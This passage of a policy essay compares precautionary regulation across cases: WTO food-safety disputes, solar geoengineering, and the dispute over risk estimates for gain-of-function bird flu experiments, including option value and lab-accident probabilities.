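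In an invented example, three foods each do 10 cents' worth of harm per kilogram, but the right rule differs for each. Beef farmers can remove all the harm by giving up hormones, which costs them 4 cents. Each cent they spend removes 2.5 cents of harm, so a total ban is right. Egg producers would have to spend 50 cents to remove the harm. Each cent would remove only a fifth of a cent of harm, so there should be no rule. For cheese, the first cent spent removes 6 cents of harm, the second removes 2, and the third removes half a cent. The right rule is a limit that cheesemakers can meet by spending 2 cents, which leaves 2 cents of harm in place.

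Sykes does not say that Europe's hormone ban met this condition. If the residues did almost no harm, hardly any spending on them was worthwhile. He claims only that a ban on one product and no rule for the other could both be correct, so the contrast alone proves nothing.

He adds that the eggs in the example still do 10 cents of harm per kilogram, so shoppers who ignore the harm will buy too many. A tax of 10 cents per kilogram would correct this, unless it cost more to collect than it was worth. If Europe was inconsistent about eggs, he thinks the inconsistency is more likely to be the lack of a tax than the lack of a ban.

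Piper remarks that only a few laboratories do the most dangerous work on pathogens. Their small number makes the experiments easier to stop than AI development, which is a reason to treat the two differently even if both could do the same damage.

The condition is hard to apply to catastrophic risks, however. It requires a probability and a price for the harm, and for METI nobody has a credible estimate of either. It also assumes that each further unit of spending achieves less than the one before. Suppose ten observatories are all determined to send the same message to the same star. Stopping some of them achieves nothing unless all ten are stopped. Someone who applied the rule to one observatory at a time would not stop even the first, because stopping it alone would not reduce the risk. The cost of stopping all ten has to be compared with the whole harm.

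Sykes accepts that comparisons work well between close substitutes. The United States banned flavoured cigarettes because they attract young people to smoking, but exempted menthol. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, while American firms made most menthol cigarettes. The government argued that banning menthol would leave smokers in withdrawal and drive them to a black market, though they could still have bought ordinary cigarettes. It offered no evidence that clove cigarettes were worse. Indonesia challenged the ban under a related agreement and won. Sykes thinks it deserved to, because the harm and the burden of control were so nearly equal that favouritism was the most likely explanation left for the exemption.

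Two laboratories that want to run the same experiment are easy to compare, like clove and menthol cigarettes. A pathogen laboratory and an AI company are harder to compare, like beef and eggs. In such cases, Sykes would have regulators judge each measure directly on its merits, because a meaningful comparison requires everything a direct judgement does, but for both measures. That seems right for deciding whether a ban is justified, but comparisons can still help regulators decide what else to review. Carbadox, for example, deserved a second look whatever the merits of the hormone ban, and Europe's Council of Ministers had begun a review of it in 1996.

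### A checklist for new risks

The most careful of these comparisons came in a 2010 ruling on New Zealand's complaint that Australia treated its apples more harshly than Japanese pears. The panel listed seven things that might justify the difference, including how easily each pest spreads, how much damage it does and how well existing controls work. Volume mattered a good deal because Australia had imported less than 1,000 tons of Japanese pears a year and expected as much as 27,000 tons of apples, which would give a pest many more chances to arrive. New Zealand lost on consistency but won the case because Australia's science was poor.

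A similar list for new and possibly catastrophic activities needs some different entries.

| Relevant difference | Definition |
|---|---|
| Size and spread of harm | How bad the harm could be, how many people would suffer it, and whether it would stay in one place or travel |
| Reversibility | Whether people could stop the harm once it had begun and repair the damage, and how long that would take |
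| Probability and quality of evidence | How likely the harm is and, as a separate matter, how good the grounds for that estimate are |
| What waiting would teach | Whether a delay would bring evidence that could change the decision, which is what gives postponement its option value |
| Cost of restraint | What people would have to give up or pay if the activity stopped, including the cost of enforcement |
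| Danger of doing nothing | The harm that the activity might have prevented and that will continue or grow without it |
| Parties able to act alone | How many people, firms or states could go ahead without anyone else's agreement; when there are many, the unilateralist's curse applies |
| Consent | Whether those who would bear the harm have agreed to the risk and were free to refuse it |

Several of these have counterparts in the WTO agreement. Article 5 requires countries to consider the scientific evidence and, for animal and plant diseases, the likely damage and the cost of control. It also lets them act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, provided they seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. It mentions the "exceptional character" of health risks that people take voluntarily. Its closest counterpart to reversibility is the cost of eradicating a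 pest. It does not cover parties acting alone, which a treaty between governments about imports has little need to do.

The harms of restraint and the dangers of doing nothing can overlap. If a ban on pathogen research would prevent the discovery of a vaccine, the lost vaccine could be listed under either heading, but listing it under both would count it twice.

The number of parties is hard to use in a comparison because it can support either more control or less. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of releasing a pathogen, the chance of at least one release is about 9.6%, which is a reason for more control. But ten laboratories are also harder and more expensive to police than one, which may be a reason for less.

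The checklist has no weights, so it can't rank every pair of risks. It gives a clear answer when one activity is at least as worrying as another on every line and more worrying on some. A government that bans the less worrying activity and permits the more worrying one then owes an explanation. In most pairs, each activity is more worrying than the other on some lines, so reasonable people who agree about every line may still disagree about which activity to restrain first.

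### Differences that serve as excuses

Someone accused of inconsistency can use any list of relevant differences to defend themselves. For example, Europe defended carbadox by pointing out that it is not a hormone, which is true but has no bearing on whether it causes cancer. Europe also said that carbadox was hard to misuse because it came in fixed doses, but the panel's experts replied that the hormones came in fixed doses too. It also said that farmers had no alternative, but an expert named one.

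These replies use two checks that anyone can apply to a proposed difference. First, the feature must be present in one case and absent from the other, which is not true of the fixed doses. Second, the difference must affect something on the checklist, and merely not being a hormone does not.

An argument can pass both checks and still be rejected. Europe also argued that carbadox left practically no residue in pork, and the panel answered that some trace always remains. Sykes objects that nobody had compared the danger from eating the pork with the danger from eating the beef. A study that Canada itself cited had called the cancer risk to consumers negligible if farmers stopped using the drug long enough before slaughter. The tribunals may therefore have mistaken a good reason for an excuse.

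The danger of doing nothing is probably the entry most open to abuse, because it depends on a claim about what would happen otherwise. Nobody can observe that, and the people who make the claim are often those who want to go ahead. When several parties are able to act alone, each can also excuse going ahead by saying that the others will do it anyway. This is sometimes true, but if each of ten firms goes ahead because it expects the other nine to, they make the prediction true themselves.

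Estimates of what restraint would cost tend to come from those who would have to pay for it, because they have the figures. A regulator can at least ask to see the accounts. Consent can be abused in a different way, when a company treats its customers' agreement as if it covered everyone else who would be harmed if things went wrong.

Opponents of an activity can always call the evidence of safety too weak or say that another year of waiting would teach something. No amount of research will satisfy them if they have not said what result would be enough. Article 5 deals with part of this problem by requiring a country that acts on insufficient evidence to look for more.

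A risk's size, spread and reversibility are harder to distort, because they depend more on how the world works than on anyone's plans, and outsiders can examine them. They can still be distorted, as Manson's complaint about the word "catastrophe" showed.

It helps to say how much risk is acceptable before knowing which activities that limit will affect. In the salmon case, the WTO's judges held that a country must define its level of protection precisely enough for others to test its measures against that level. Otherwise, a tribunal may infer the level from what the country does. Australia had said it wanted the risk to be very low but not necessarily zero, which was hard to reconcile with a complete ban on salmon.

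## When acting and refraining are both dangerous: solar geoengineering

Precaution is easiest to apply when the present situation is safe and only the new activity is dangerous. Solar geoengineering is a harder case because the planet is already warming, so a government accepts some dangers if it reflects sunlight and different ones if it refuses. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that most choices carry risks either way, and that strong versions of the precautionary principle therefore defeat themselves.

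### The self-defeat objection

Suppose a principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, even if nobody has proved that it would. A ban or a delay is also a step, and it can cause serious harm too. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and holding back a drug for further tests leaves some patients untreated. So the principle forbids the activity, the ban and every compromise between them, which leaves anyone who follows it with no permitted option.

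People nevertheless feel that the principle gives them guidance. Sunstein argues that this is because they apply it only to the dangers they notice. They notice some and miss others because a recent disaster makes certain dangers easy to recall, losses weigh more heavily than missed gains, and many people assume that nature is benign. If he is right, a person could reach opposite verdicts on similar risks by noticing different dangers in each.

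The objection does not apply to a weak version of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, which states only that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. But this version is little help with geoengineering, because the outcomes of acting and refraining are both uncertain.

### The dangers on each side

Warming could become far worse than it is now. Baum points to wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, people cannot cool themselves by sweating, and they die unless they find shelter such as an air-conditioned room. Nowhere passed this limit when he wrote in 2014, but under some scenarios much of the world's land sometimes would, and civilisation might collapse in the hotter regions.

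Particles in the stratosphere could begin to lower the average global temperature within months, according to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of geoengineering. The cooling would be uneven and would unavoidably change rainfall too. For some regions, climate models differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Scientists may be able to reduce the part of this uncertainty that comes from differences between the models, but not the part that comes from chaotic variation in the climate itself.

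*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), a review of the catastrophic risks of stratospheric particles, concludes that monsoon regions would probably get less rain if the cooling were large. It finds no direct environmental effect that looks capable of causing a global catastrophe, though it does not rule out an unforeseen tipping point. Like Baum, it ranks a sudden stop as the greatest danger. Greenhouse gases can keep accumulating while the particles are in place, so the harm from a stop depends on how much warming the particles are hiding. It would be unpleasant at half a degree and could be ruinous at three or four.

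In ordinary times, the injections are unlikely to stop, because everyone would have a strong reason to continue them. Baum thinks people would have to be incompetent or malicious to let them stop. Even then, somebody could avoid the shock by resuming the injections within several months. To cause the shock, an event would therefore have to prevent every capable country from resuming them for months, which a strike or a factory fire would not do.

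A nuclear war or a severe pandemic might stop geoengineering suddenly, and Baum calls the result a "double catastrophe". Survivors of the first disaster would face temperatures rising so fast that farmers could not tell which crops to plant. He thinks this could even end in human extinction. The risk is also hard to assess, because the chance of a sudden stop depends mostly on the chance of some other catastrophe. Geoengineering may do little to cause that catastrophe, but it would make recovery much harder.

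### Peterson's proof that precaution is incoherent

Geoengineering thus looks like the kind of case Sunstein had in mind. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a more technical objection to the precautionary principle. He argued that anyone who uses it to choose between actions must break some other reasonable rule of choice, not that the principle contradicts itself.

His proof concerns a person who knows the possible outcomes of each act and can say roughly how likely they are, though not with precise probabilities. Some of the outcomes are "fatal", meaning bad enough to trigger precaution. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of the proof's strongest form:

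1. **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only where the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
2. **The Archimedean condition.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good (but not fatal) one more likely, some appreciable fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
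3. **Dominance.** Never prefer an act to one whose results are at least as good whatever the world turns out to be like.
4. **Total order.** Preferences cover every pair of acts, never run in both directions at once and never go round in a circle.

Peterson proved that no set of preferences can satisfy all four. He thought the last three were reasonable, so he rejected the first. In his view, the precautionary principle may guide what people believe or how they go about deciding, but they cannot use it to choose an action.

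An example with probabilities, which the proof itself does not use, shows where the trouble comes from.

| Outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both acts have an expected value of zero. The second has a lower chance of the best result but also a lower chance of the worst, so someone who balances gains against losses may regard the two as equally good. Now suppose that only −10 counts as fatal. The first act has a 25% chance of that outcome and the second has a 15% chance. If that difference is large enough to matter, the precautionary condition requires preferring the second act, so the two can't be equally good.

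Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its premises. He first objects that it requires a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many defenders of precaution think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. For example, the people who approved chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators did not foresee damage to the ozone layer. If he is right, the proof covers only some of the cases in which people appeal to precaution.

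His second objection is that the Archimedean condition denies the idea behind precaution. Peterson himself describes that idea as the view that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up an enormous benefit. Anyone who holds this view already rejects the claim that ordinary gains and fatal losses can balance, so the conflict between the two conditions is unsurprising.

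The last objection is that the precautionary condition compares acts only by their single most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines a team sent to repair a leaking nuclear plant by one of two methods. To put invented numbers on his example, suppose the first method kills the team in one situation, which has a 10% chance, and the second kills it in six situations with a 4% chance each, or 24% in all. Applying Peterson's condition means comparing 10% with 4% and choosing the second method, which is absurd because that method is more than twice as likely to kill the team. Describing the six situations as one would reverse the choice.

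This last objection shows that Peterson formulated precaution badly, but a better formulation would not remove the clash in the table, where each act has only one fatal outcome. The second objection does more to remove it, but anyone who accepts that objection and rejects the Archimedean condition must be ready to refuse enormous ordinary benefits to avoid an appreciable increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. Even that commitment settles little for geoengineering, because both acting and refraining have possible fatal outcomes. A coherent precautionary rule would recommend whichever is less likely to end in catastrophe, and nobody knows which that is.

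### Steel's answer

Steel replies to the self-defeat objection by requiring people to choose one version of the precautionary principle, with a fixed harm condition and a fixed standard of evidence, before they apply it. They apply that version first to the activity and then to the precaution they propose. Under his consistency requirement, a version that also counts against the precaution cannot justify it. A second requirement, efficiency, favours the less costly of the remaining precautions. He calls the two requirements together proportionality.

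One version Steel favours restricts any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. It restricts greenhouse gas emissions but allows a carbon tax, which in Steel's view does not meet that description. Sunstein's argument fails here because this version does not restrict everything that might do some serious harm, which would be almost everything.

Geoengineering is a harder test. A double catastrophe is a plausible mechanism of harm, so Steel's version counts against putting particles in the stratosphere. A permanent ban also fails as a precaution, because it too has a plausible mechanism of harm. Warming might pass the limits of human endurance when no one could cool the planet quickly. Geoengineering was first proposed by its advocates as a precaution against warming, but it fails in that role too because of the possible double catastrophe. Steel's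 version therefore supports cutting emissions, but neither banning geoengineering nor using it.

Steel allows people to adjust the version of the precautionary principle they use, which here lets them reach whichever answer they like. If they count only harms that could end civilisation, and assume that civilisation could survive the warming but not a sudden stop to geoengineering, the ban passes. They could instead require harms that scientists have observed or that well-tested models predict. This excludes the collapse of civilisation after a double catastrophe, which depends on guesses about a war and its aftermath. Warming still qualifies if, as Steel thinks, a catastrophe means severe harm to many millions of people, so the ban fails and geoengineering passes.

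Each of these versions is consistent in Steel's sense, so his requirement gives no basis for choosing between them. He has answered the claim that precaution must forbid everything, but the hard question is now which version to choose. Boyer-Kassem, writing as Thomas Boyer, makes a similar point in the otherwise favourable *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Boyer, 2019), concluding that Steel offers no ready-made rule that people could apply without value judgements.

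The requirement is still useful because it rules out applying a strict standard to the particles and a lax one to the ban. It also lets critics hold a person to the same standard later. Someone who dismisses the double catastrophe for lack of observed evidence will have difficulty objecting to METI, for which there is no such evidence either. Some mild precautions also pass under many versions. Postponing the use of particles while scientists study them would fail only if the delay itself created a plausible path to catastrophe.

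### Comparing like with like

In 2024, expert groups advising the European Commission reported on solar geoengineering, and one concluded that precaution justified a temporary moratorium on large outdoor experiments. Davies and Vinders (2025) argue in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety* that the reports misapplied the precautionary principle, because the experts examined the dangers of geoengineering but not the danger of lacking it if emission cuts fail. The experts in effect assumed that because a low-emissions world would be safe, it must be safe to pursue only low emissions, even though the world might not achieve them.

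Other assessments lean the opposite way, in favour of solar geoengineering. McLaren (2023), in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, observes that researchers almost always model a well-governed programme, as if a single decision-maker ran it for the whole planet, and often tune it to minimise side effects. Comparing that programme with a world in which governments fail to cut emissions assumes that politics would work for geoengineering but not for emissions cuts.

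McLaren proposes matching the assumptions. A comparison that assumes geoengineering is managed well should also assume that emissions are managed well, and one that assumes the worst case for geoengineering should assume the worst case for emissions. The comparison should include only the part of the climate risk that geoengineering could remove, which excludes ocean acidification. It should also count any weakening of emission cuts as a harm of geoengineering, and consider what other policies could achieve.

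If governments cut emissions quickly, a thin layer of particles would probably provide enough cooling, and a sudden stop would do limited damage. If they don't, much more cooling would be needed, and a sudden stop would cause much more warming. Geoengineering is therefore most dangerous in the future in which people would most want it. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, doesn't settle whether to use geoengineering while people disagree about which worst case is least bad.

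### Whether research should stop

The comparison so far has been about deploying the particles, which would change the climate of the whole planet. Computer modelling releases nothing, and small outdoor trials can use so little material that they have no significant effect beyond the site. Somebody can therefore consistently support both kinds of research while opposing deployment. As trials grow, they begin to resemble small-scale deployment, so a government that permits them needs to specify a limit.

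Davies and Vinders, who received funding from a European project on responsible geoengineering research, call research the usual precautionary response to uncertainty. They write that nobody has ever used the precautionary principle in European Union law to restrain research, since the principle exists to make decisions better informed. The case against geoengineering research is unusual because it is mostly about the political effects of the work rather than physical danger.

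The most common worry about research is that it will weaken emission cuts by leading voters and governments to believe that technology will soon solve the problem. Davies and Vinders compare opposing the research for this reason to opposing lung cancer research in case it encourages smoking. The comparison is somewhat flawed, because smokers mostly harm themselves, while emissions harm everyone. The worry also has some basis. In July 2026 a former adviser to Donald Trump recommended the research to Republicans partly because it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline, according to Hiar (2026), in *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*.

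Even so, the size of the effect matters. Suppose, for illustration, that research led governments to relax and so was certain to add 0.1°C of warming. Suppose it also produced a method that would spare people 0.5°C, but only if emission cuts failed badly. If the chance of such failure is 10%, the expected benefit is 0.05°C and the research does more harm than good. If the chance is 30%, the expected benefit is 0.15°C and the research is worthwhile, at least before counting side effects. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities, and Davies and Vinders say experts are very far from agreeing about the political effects.

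Another argument is that research leads to deployment. Institutions and careers come to depend on a technique, and people who have spent decades developing it will want it used. The reply is that ignorance may lead to deployment too, if a frightened government acts in an emergency without knowing what the particles will do. The first argument applies more strongly to a company that needs customers than to a university group studying rainfall.

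Opponents also fear conflict, since a country that seems close to controlling the climate may alarm its neighbours. Davies and Vinders answer all three arguments by pointing out that a lawful precaution must be no more restrictive than necessary. Before stopping the research, a government should ask whether it could instead keep its emission targets legally separate from any geoengineering programme, explain to the public that particles are at best a partial measure, and negotiate with other countries. This seems a good answer for modelling and small trials, provided governments do these things rather than just promise to.

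Supporters can also expect too much of research. A trial too small to affect the climate cannot show directly how the monsoon would respond, and better models won't remove the uncertainty that comes from chaos in the climate system. Waiting and studying would teach people a good deal about particles and instruments, but less about how geoengineering would change a given country's climate.

### What governments, scientists and companies have done

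In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision that already separates research from use. They agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until it had an adequate scientific basis, and they exempted small studies in controlled settings. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

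Some experiments have been stopped for reasons that had little to do with physical danger. Researchers at Harvard University planned to release at most a few kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. In 2021 they called off a preliminary flight over northern Sweden, which would have released no particles, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The same year, the city of Alameda in California stopped a test of sea-salt mist meant to brighten clouds.

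In 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international agreement never to use solar geoengineering. It would end public funding for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments and refuse patents. The campaign for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement opposes even exploring such "planetary techno-fixes" as a policy option, and hundreds of researchers have signed its open letter. They mainly argue that no existing institution could govern the technology fairly. Critics, including scientists who signed a rival letter in 2023, reply that governments need the knowledge anyway, if only to judge what another country is doing. Davies and Vinders add that a permanent decision either way would be irrational, and unlawful in the European Union, because precautionary measures must remain open to review. Countries have twice proposed resolutions on solar geoengineering at the United Nations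 Environment Assembly, but Lazard reports that the assembly adopted neither.

Britain, by contrast, is funding research. In 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, announced about £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments. The government said it had no plans to deploy the technology. These positions are consistent, because a government can study a technology in case of an emergency while hoping never to use it.

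The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). If one country or company could cool the planet alone, the party that most overrated the benefits might decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. However, research reported in *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard, 2026) found that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature.

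The American states of Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida ban both research on solar geoengineering and its deployment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. In the latest legislative session, lawmakers in 29 states introduced 70 such bills, and one passed. The Federation opposes the bans and blames them on misinformation, especially the false belief that the trails behind aircraft are secret chemical spraying. Hiar (2026) reports in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* that a campaign called the GeoFight is trying to build support for restrictions through lawsuits and social media.

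Florida's law treats similar emissions differently depending on their purpose. It prohibits releasing substances into the atmosphere "for the express purpose" of affecting the weather, the climate or the intensity of sunlight. Burning coal releases sulphur that also reflects sunlight, but the law does not cover it because cooling is not the purpose. Purpose doesn't change what a particle does in the air, but it can still be relevant, since people who cool the planet deliberately will probably want to do it on a larger scale and for longer. That would justify a limit on quantity better than a ban on a trial that releases a few kilograms.

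By late 2026 the taboo had weakened, though no government had deployed the technology. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October for a summit on intervening in the climate, and remained divided over money, governance and deployment. In Hiar's *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (2026), two former officials said that policymakers in the United States and the European Union were privately considering the technology, and some mainstream environmental groups had begun to call openly for research.

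In the same month, the Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska took a middle course after a company's cloud-seeding tests surprised residents. Its new law requires anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate there to disclose their plans and obtain a permit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls it the first such law in the world. A permit system is easier to defend under Steel's test than a ban, because officials can refuse dangerous trials and still learn from harmless ones. But the borough has no authority outside its borders, and particles injected into the stratosphere from another country could still change its weather.

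## When research reduces one risk and creates another: gain-of-function experiments

Scientists can study solar geoengineering without running the risk that worries people most, because a few kilograms of particles cannot change the climate. Research on pathogens, by contrast, can create the risk it is meant to reduce. A virologist who wants to know whether a bird flu virus could begin to spread between people may make a version that does, and an accident with it might start the pandemic she hoped to prevent. That danger makes it harder to follow the advice to wait and find out more.

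### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately, explained why it can be better to delay an irreversible step. They studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. A developer who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but one who builds cannot restore the wilderness. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, waiting keeps both choices open. The benefit of waiting is called option value, and it exists even for someone with no particular dislike of risk. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

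An invented example shows how it works. An irreversible step gains 20 if it is harmless and loses 100 if it is harmful, and there is a 10% chance that it is harmful. Never taking the step is worth 0. Taking it now is worth

(0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 100) = 8,

so someone who had to decide today by expected value would go ahead. Now suppose that waiting a year costs 2 and reveals for certain whether the step is harmful. Anyone who waits will take the step only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth

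(0.9 × 20) − 2 = 16.

That is twice the value of acting at once, which was already a good bet. But if the year brings no new information, the gamble stays the same and the delay reduces its value by 2. Waiting is then worth 8 − 2 = 6, which is less than acting at once.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net gain from waiting, which are easy to confuse. For someone who is going to wait anyway, learning raises the value of waiting from 6 to 16, so it is worth 10. The net gain from waiting over acting now is only 8, because the delay itself loses 2. People who argue for a pause tend to have the larger figure in mind.

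Sometimes waiting alone reveals nothing and only an experiment will. Suppose the experiment also costs 2 and reveals the truth, but has a chance q of causing the loss of 100 itself. It is then worth

16 − 100q.

If q is above 8%, the experiment is worse than taking the step without knowing. If q is above 16%, it is worse than never taking the step. The second threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 10,000 and everything else stayed the same, that threshold would be 0.16%.

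The argument is strongest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. When a government can choose how much of something to do, uncertainty and irreversibility do not always favour doing less at first, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that they favour it more often than economists had recognised. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths that a vaccine would have prevented.

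### The bird flu experiments and two pauses

In the early 2000s the bird flu virus H5N1 killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that all the mutations already occurred in wild strains, though no single strain had them all, which suggested that the virus might be evolving this ability naturally. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached much the same conclusion through a different experiment. According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*, both teams were looking for genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses.

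The US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers, fearing that the details would help someone make a weapon. Publication is itself irreversible, because readers would still know the results even if the laboratory destroyed the virus. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on this kind of work, but it lasted more than eight months. Both papers came out that year.

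Twenty-two virologists then wrote to *Science* and *Nature*, announcing that they hoped to do similar experiments on H7N9, another deadly bird flu. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, objected that there were no international rules for deciding whether such a project should go ahead. Later in 2014 the United States paused funding for the most worrying experiments until officials knew more about their risks and usefulness. The pause lasted until 2017, when the government issued guidance for reviewing proposals case by case.

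### The dispute over the numbers

The second pause began amid a quarrel about how dangerous the experiments were. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk from accident records. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories working with dangerous agents reported four infections of staff in facilities at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years, one laboratory-year being one laboratory operating for one year. That comes to roughly a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives

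0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%,

or between about 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes an estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The estimate draws on past pandemics to assume that 24% to 38% of the world's population would catch the virus, and that between 1% and 60% of those people would die. The expected deaths are averages over many laboratory-years, nearly all with no deaths and a very few with millions.

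Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records, multiplied together a series of reductions, and concluded that an infection at his own facility would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

| Fouchier's assumption | How far it lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | About 4 times |
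| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 times |
| Staff have had a vaccine against the virus | About 3 times |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus if infected | 100 times |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 times |
| The altered virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 times |

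Together these lower the risk by a factor of about 11 million. The last three rows, which concern whether an infected worker would infect anyone else, account for a factor of 20,000. The accident records do not directly support those rows. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) notes that none of the 11 infections reported at all containment levels spread to a second person. But as Fouchier himself points out, none of the 11 was viral, so they are a poor guide to whether flu would spread.

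Fouchier is right that an average over American laboratories may overstate the danger at a facility built specially for this work, and he acknowledges that the tenfold reduction for equipment and training is his own assumption. But he multiplies the reductions as if the precautions worked independently, and both the drugs and the quarantine depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If, say, one exposure in ten went unnoticed, the two measures together would reduce the risk about tenfold rather than 500-fold. His estimate is also so low that it is smaller than the chance that he has made a mistake. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that his reasoning is badly wrong and the true risk is 0.01% a year. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10 million a year, thousands of times his figure.

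Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed his first row. Even if no accidents have been recorded, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is about 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% they had started from. They added that staff at high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan had caught viruses at work, and that laboratories usually under-report infections.

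The two sides also disagreed about how deadly an escaped virus would be. Fouchier thought a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people. He also thought the 60% death rate was a large overestimate because officials never hear about mild cases. Both objections seem reasonable, and they weaken the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range more than the bottom.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later carried out a much more detailed assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance that an accident with this research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Gryphon judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as high, which doubles the total. If a quarter of the work takes place in the United States, the worldwide risk is four times that, or 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The range is wide, but even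 the low end is not negligible.

### What a pause can teach

Whether a pause has option value depends on what people learn during it. Accident records accumulate too slowly to help much. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's rule, it would take 30,000 laboratory-years without an escape to show from the record alone that the chance of an escape is below 0.01% per laboratory-year. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts 14 laboratories that in 2017 were working on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals. Fourteen laboratories would need more than 2,000 years to build up that record. During a pause the record does not grow at all, because the laboratories are not doing the work.

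A pause is useful only if people use it for other work, such as testing how well the precautions work or finding a safer way to answer the same question. The 2014 pause had some option value because the government asked for a quantitative risk assessment while funding was suspended. A pause without such work resembles the example in which waiting is worth 6.

The experiments also have their own q. A single laboratory may be unlikely to cause a disaster in any one year, but 14 laboratories working for ten years make 140 laboratory-years. If the chance of causing a pandemic is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one over that period is about 1.4%, rising to about 13% if the yearly chance is 0.1%. The 2026 study examines whether routinely testing staff for infection would reduce the danger. Routine testing deserves attention because it would catch some of the unnoticed exposures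 that Fouchier's calculation leaves out while letting the research continue.

### Whether safer research would do as well

Fouchier observes that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. He may well be right, but this favours the experiments only if they make natural pandemics rarer or less deadly. One pandemic in 30 years is about 3.3% a year. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, experiments with a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year of starting a pandemic would have to remove 0.5% to 24% of the natural danger to offset the danger they add. The lower figure looks achievable, but the higher one would require a major advance in preventing pandemics.

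There is little evidence that gain-of-function experiments have reduced the risk of a pandemic. Fouchier cites two articles from 2014 in which flu researchers describe using such experiments to help choose vaccine viruses and monitor wild strains, but he lists predicting and preventing pandemics among the "longer-term aims". Writing in Scientific American during the funding pause, Lipsitch argued that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genome in ways scientists had barely begun to understand, and that attempts to predict pandemic risk had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. If a mutation that matters in one strain does little in another, checking wild viruses for mutations identified in the laboratory could raise false alarms and miss real threats.

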